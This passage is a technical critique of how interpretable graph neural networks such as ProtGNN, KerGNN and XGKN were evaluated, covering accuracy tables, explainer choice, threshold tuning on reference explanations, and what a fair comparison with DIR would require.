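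The other models also needed post-hoc explainers. For GIN and GAT, Proszewska and Siddharth used IntegratedGradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For ProtGNN they used ShapleyValueSampling, which estimates Shapley values by adding parts of the input in random orders. The instance-level scores therefore measure each model together with its explainer.

### Predictive accuracy on common data

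The table gives accuracy in percent. BAMultiShapes is the dataset that Christiansen and colleagues call BaMS. IMDB-B and IMDB-M are collections of social graphs.

| Model | BA-2motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG | PROTEINS | IMDB-B | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 92.4 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 45.1 |
| GIN | 99.6 | 94.5 | 81.5 | 75.4 | 70.0 | 45.0 |
| ProtGNN | 100.0 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 66.1 | 78.3 | 45.2 |
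| GKNN | 99.2 | 90.7 | 75.7 | 68.5 | 61.1 | 44.1 |
| KerGNN | 99.4 | 90.4 | 81.9 | 70.7 | 71.1 | 43.7 |
| XGKN | 100.0 | 92.8 | 84.2 | 74.5 | 71.3 | 45.6 |

On PROTEINS, ProtGNN trails GIN by 9.3 points, or about 3.5 standard errors if the accuracies come from ten splits, as the explanation scores do. That gap is too large to call the accuracies of the first five models comparable, as Proszewska and Siddharth do, though the description is fair for most of the differences on MUTAG, where the standard deviations are 6 to 10 points. Zhang and colleagues reported that ProtGNN roughly matches ordinary GNNs, but they didn't test it on PROTEINS.

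Two other studies ran ProtGNN and KerGNN on the same data, and both averaged over three runs. The first, *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs* (2024), introduced GIP. The second, by Yang and colleagues, largely followed the first study's design.

| Study | MUTAG, ProtGNN | MUTAG, KerGNN | PROTEINS, ProtGNN | PROTEINS, KerGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proszewska and Siddharth | 89.4 | 81.9 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
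| *Unveiling Global Interactive Patterns across Graphs* | 81.7 | 72.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | 80.3 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.1 |

ProtGNN leads on MUTAG by 7 to 9 points in every study, but KerGNN leads on PROTEINS only in the first. The same model's accuracy varies by up to 12 points between studies, which is more than most of the gaps between models within a study. Proszewska and Siddharth's 2024 paper lists KerGNN at 75.8% on PROTEINS with a fixed set of splits, five points above the AIM result.

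Even ProtGNN's lead over KerGNN on MUTAG depends on the measure. Two thirds of the molecules are mutagenic, so a model biased towards that class can score higher on accuracy. The two other studies also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On F1, ProtGNN's lead shrinks to 62.7 against 61.4 in the GIP paper, and KerGNN leads by 62.1 to 61.2 in Yang and colleagues' results.

The difference in training time is much clearer. In the GIP paper, ProtGNN took 8,921 seconds to train on MUTAG and KerGNN took 401. On COLLAB, ProtGNN took 34,794 seconds and KerGNN took 1,875.

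### Match with the known motif

Proszewska and Siddharth first tried several explainers on each model to find a suitable one. The table gives A1 on BA-2motifs, and a dash marks pairs they didn't report.

| Model | GNNExplainer | IntegratedGradients | ShapleyValueSampling | SHAPExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | – |
| GAT | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.24 | – |
| ProtGNN | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
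| GKNN | – | – | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| KerGNN | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| XGKN | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

A BA-2motifs graph has 25 nodes, five of them in the motif, so marking every node scores 0.20. Using GAT's attention weights as the explanation also scores 0.20. A score of 0.33 could mean that seven nodes are marked and three of them are in the motif, and 0.50 could mean that four of the seven are.

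In the final comparison, with one explainer per model, GIN scores 0.51, GKNN 0.49, and ProtGNN and KerGNN 0.33 each. GIN, an ordinary network with a post-hoc explainer, does at least as well as the three networks designed to be interpretable, but the deviations are large, at 0.11 for GIN and 0.12 for KerGNN.

The choice of explainer affects the results as much as the choice of model. Changing the explainer raises GKNN's score from 0.20 to 0.49 and XGKN's from 0.10 to 0.50. SHAPExplainer is clearly the most accurate for these two models. For KerGNN, it ties with IntegratedGradients but is faster (0.06 seconds against 0.59). With ProtGNN, it takes 47 seconds because it has to search for subgraphs.

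The choice of ShapleyValueSampling for ProtGNN is questionable. On MUTAG it scores 0.65, while GNNExplainer scores 0.76, a score that would put ProtGNN level with KerGNN. GNNExplainer does worse on BA-2motifs, which may justify rejecting it. But IntegratedGradients scores within 0.01 of ShapleyValueSampling on both datasets and takes 0.01 seconds instead of 2 to 4. The researchers' rule was to prefer the faster explainer when scores are similar, so they should have chosen IntegratedGradients.

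Most models score similarly on MUTAG. Of the 17 model-explainer pairs tested on it before XGKN, 13 score between 0.70 and 0.79. If the reference explanation covers most of each molecule, marking every atom might score about as well, so that baseline is worth calculating before interpreting the differences.

The GIP paper scored explanations by a trained GNN's confidence in the right class. KerGNN scored higher than ProtGNN on MUTAG (86.9 to 69.7) but lower on ENZYMES (63.0 to 86.5).

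### When changed concepts leave the explanation unchanged

ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity but worse on robustness. Proszewska and Siddharth suspect that its sampling of subgraphs makes it less robust. Its explainer also samples randomly, so the lower robustness may come from the explainer rather than the model.

All three self-explainable networks had low consistency, especially on real data. For the kernel networks, retraining is probably the cause, since SHAPExplainer involves little randomness once the model is fixed. Networks with similar accuracy can learn different filters, so their explanations can highlight different nodes. A chemist who retrains the model might get a different explanation for the same molecule.

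Damaging the concepts had little effect on the marked nodes. Proszewska and Siddharth conclude that the models may not use their concepts as effectively as intended. For KerGNN, a more specific reason may be the random walk kernel. When all nodes have the same feature, a random filter only reweights the walk counts, so nodes in dense neighbourhoods still rank high. The explanation can then stay almost the same even when the drawn filter changes completely.

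The same property helps explain why many concepts were redundant. Filters that weight the same walk counts differently still produce strongly correlated scores. ProtGNN's redundancy is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that half of the prototypes give almost the same predictions as the full set.

### XGKN

XGKN keeps KerGNN's trainable filters and makes four changes:

- The kernel counts only walks that start at the centre node of a neighbourhood.
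- The network normalises the node features, so that responses from different filters are easier to compare.
- An entropy formula replaces the sum over nodes.
- A single linear layer, with batch normalisation before it, usually replaces the multi-layer classifier.

A star with one hub and four leaves shows the effect of the first change. With a radius of two steps, every node's neighbourhood is the whole star, so KerGNN gives all five nodes the same response, which is 66 for a one-edge filter and walks up to length 2. If only walks from the centre node count, the response is 18 for the hub and 12 for each leaf. The response now describes the node itself, which makes SHAPExplainer's rule of crediting the centre more reasonable.

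For the third change, $R_{vi}$ is the response of filter $i$ at node $v$, and the filter's score for the graph is

$$f_{\mathrm{agg}}^{(i)}(R) = \sum_v \frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}\,\log\frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R\rVert}$$

Suppose $\lVert R\rVert$ is the sum of all responses and one filter accounts for half of it. The filter's score is −0.35 if that half comes from a single node and −1.50 if it is spread evenly over ten. A plain sum would be the same in both cases, so a classifier using it couldn't distinguish a sharp match from a diffuse one.

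| Measure and dataset | ProtGNN | GKNN | KerGNN | XGKN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, BA-2motifs | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| A1, BAMultiShapes | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| A1, MUTAG | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| A2, BA-2motifs | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.77 | – |
| A2, BAMultiShapes | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | – |
| A2, MUTAG | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.81 | – |

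XGKN improves on KerGNN in every row, though barely for A2 on MUTAG. It only matches GIN on BA-2motifs and MUTAG, but clearly beats it on BAMultiShapes. Its filters are no closer to the planted motifs than GKNN's, but XGKN trains by gradient descent, which avoids GKNN's slow random edits. Proszewska and Siddharth also report that XGKN's explanations isolate the necessary nodes better and respond more to changes in the filters. Because XGKN makes all four changes at once, these results don't show which of them helps.

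The disagreement between explainers is more troubling. On BA-2motifs, the three standard explainers score 0.10 to 0.16 for XGKN, below the 0.20 from marking every node, while SHAPExplainer scores 0.50. The standard methods may work poorly on kernel networks, but A1 can't show which explainer is right about what XGKN computed, because it measures agreement with the motif.

### Thresholds chosen with the answer in hand

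For each experiment, Proszewska and Siddharth tried nine values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the highest A1, or the highest sum of I1 and I2 where the motif was unknown. The reported scores are therefore best cases. Someone with a new dataset and no reference explanations can't use A1 to choose $p$.

The researchers tested how much this matters by moving $p$ one step in either direction. For XGKN on BA-2motifs, A1 falls from 0.50 to 0.49 one way and to 0.38 the other. On BAMultiShapes it falls from 0.31 to 0.22 or 0.20, which removes the lead over GIN. They report no statistically significant differences, but the drop from 0.50 to 0.38 is significant. Over ten splits, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.06, it gives a $t$ value of about 3.2, well above the usual cut-off of about 2.1. A simple remedy would be to choose $p$ on validation graphs and report the score on separate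 test graphs.

### What a fair comparison with DIR would need

AIM's experiments didn't include DIR, and existing scores can't replace the missing comparison. Miao and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of 82.8 for DIR's edge scores on BA-2motifs, but ROC-AUC evaluates a complete ranking of edges, while A1 evaluates one set of nodes. If a ranking of 25 nodes starts with four background nodes, followed by the five motif nodes, its ROC-AUC is 80. Its IoU is 0.11 if the explanation takes the top five nodes and 0.56 if it takes the top nine.

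A fair test would score all models on the same units, either by collecting the nodes that DIR's selected edges touch or by giving the other models edge scores. It would also handle explanation size the same way for every model. For the other models, $p$ was tuned after training with almost no extra computation, but DIR uses its share $r$ during training, so each value requires training a new model. Fixing the number of nodes in every model's explanation would avoid this problem.

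DIR has no prototypes or filters, so A2 and M1 to M3 don't apply. The self-consistency check by Tai and colleagues, adapted to the fixed share of edges that DIR selects, can partly replace them, but it tests only stability.

All models should use the same encoder where their design allows it, because DIR's accuracy depends on the encoder it uses. Each model should also be run with many random seeds. Over ten seeds, Miao and colleagues found that DIR had a mean ROC-AUC of 64.4 on their molecular dataset, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points.

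Finally, the data should include a spurious pattern that changes between training and testing, as in Spurious-Motif. Testing on that dataset would also show whether ProtGNN's "house" prototypes and KerGNN's filters contain the house or the tree. None of AIM's six datasets was designed to test this.
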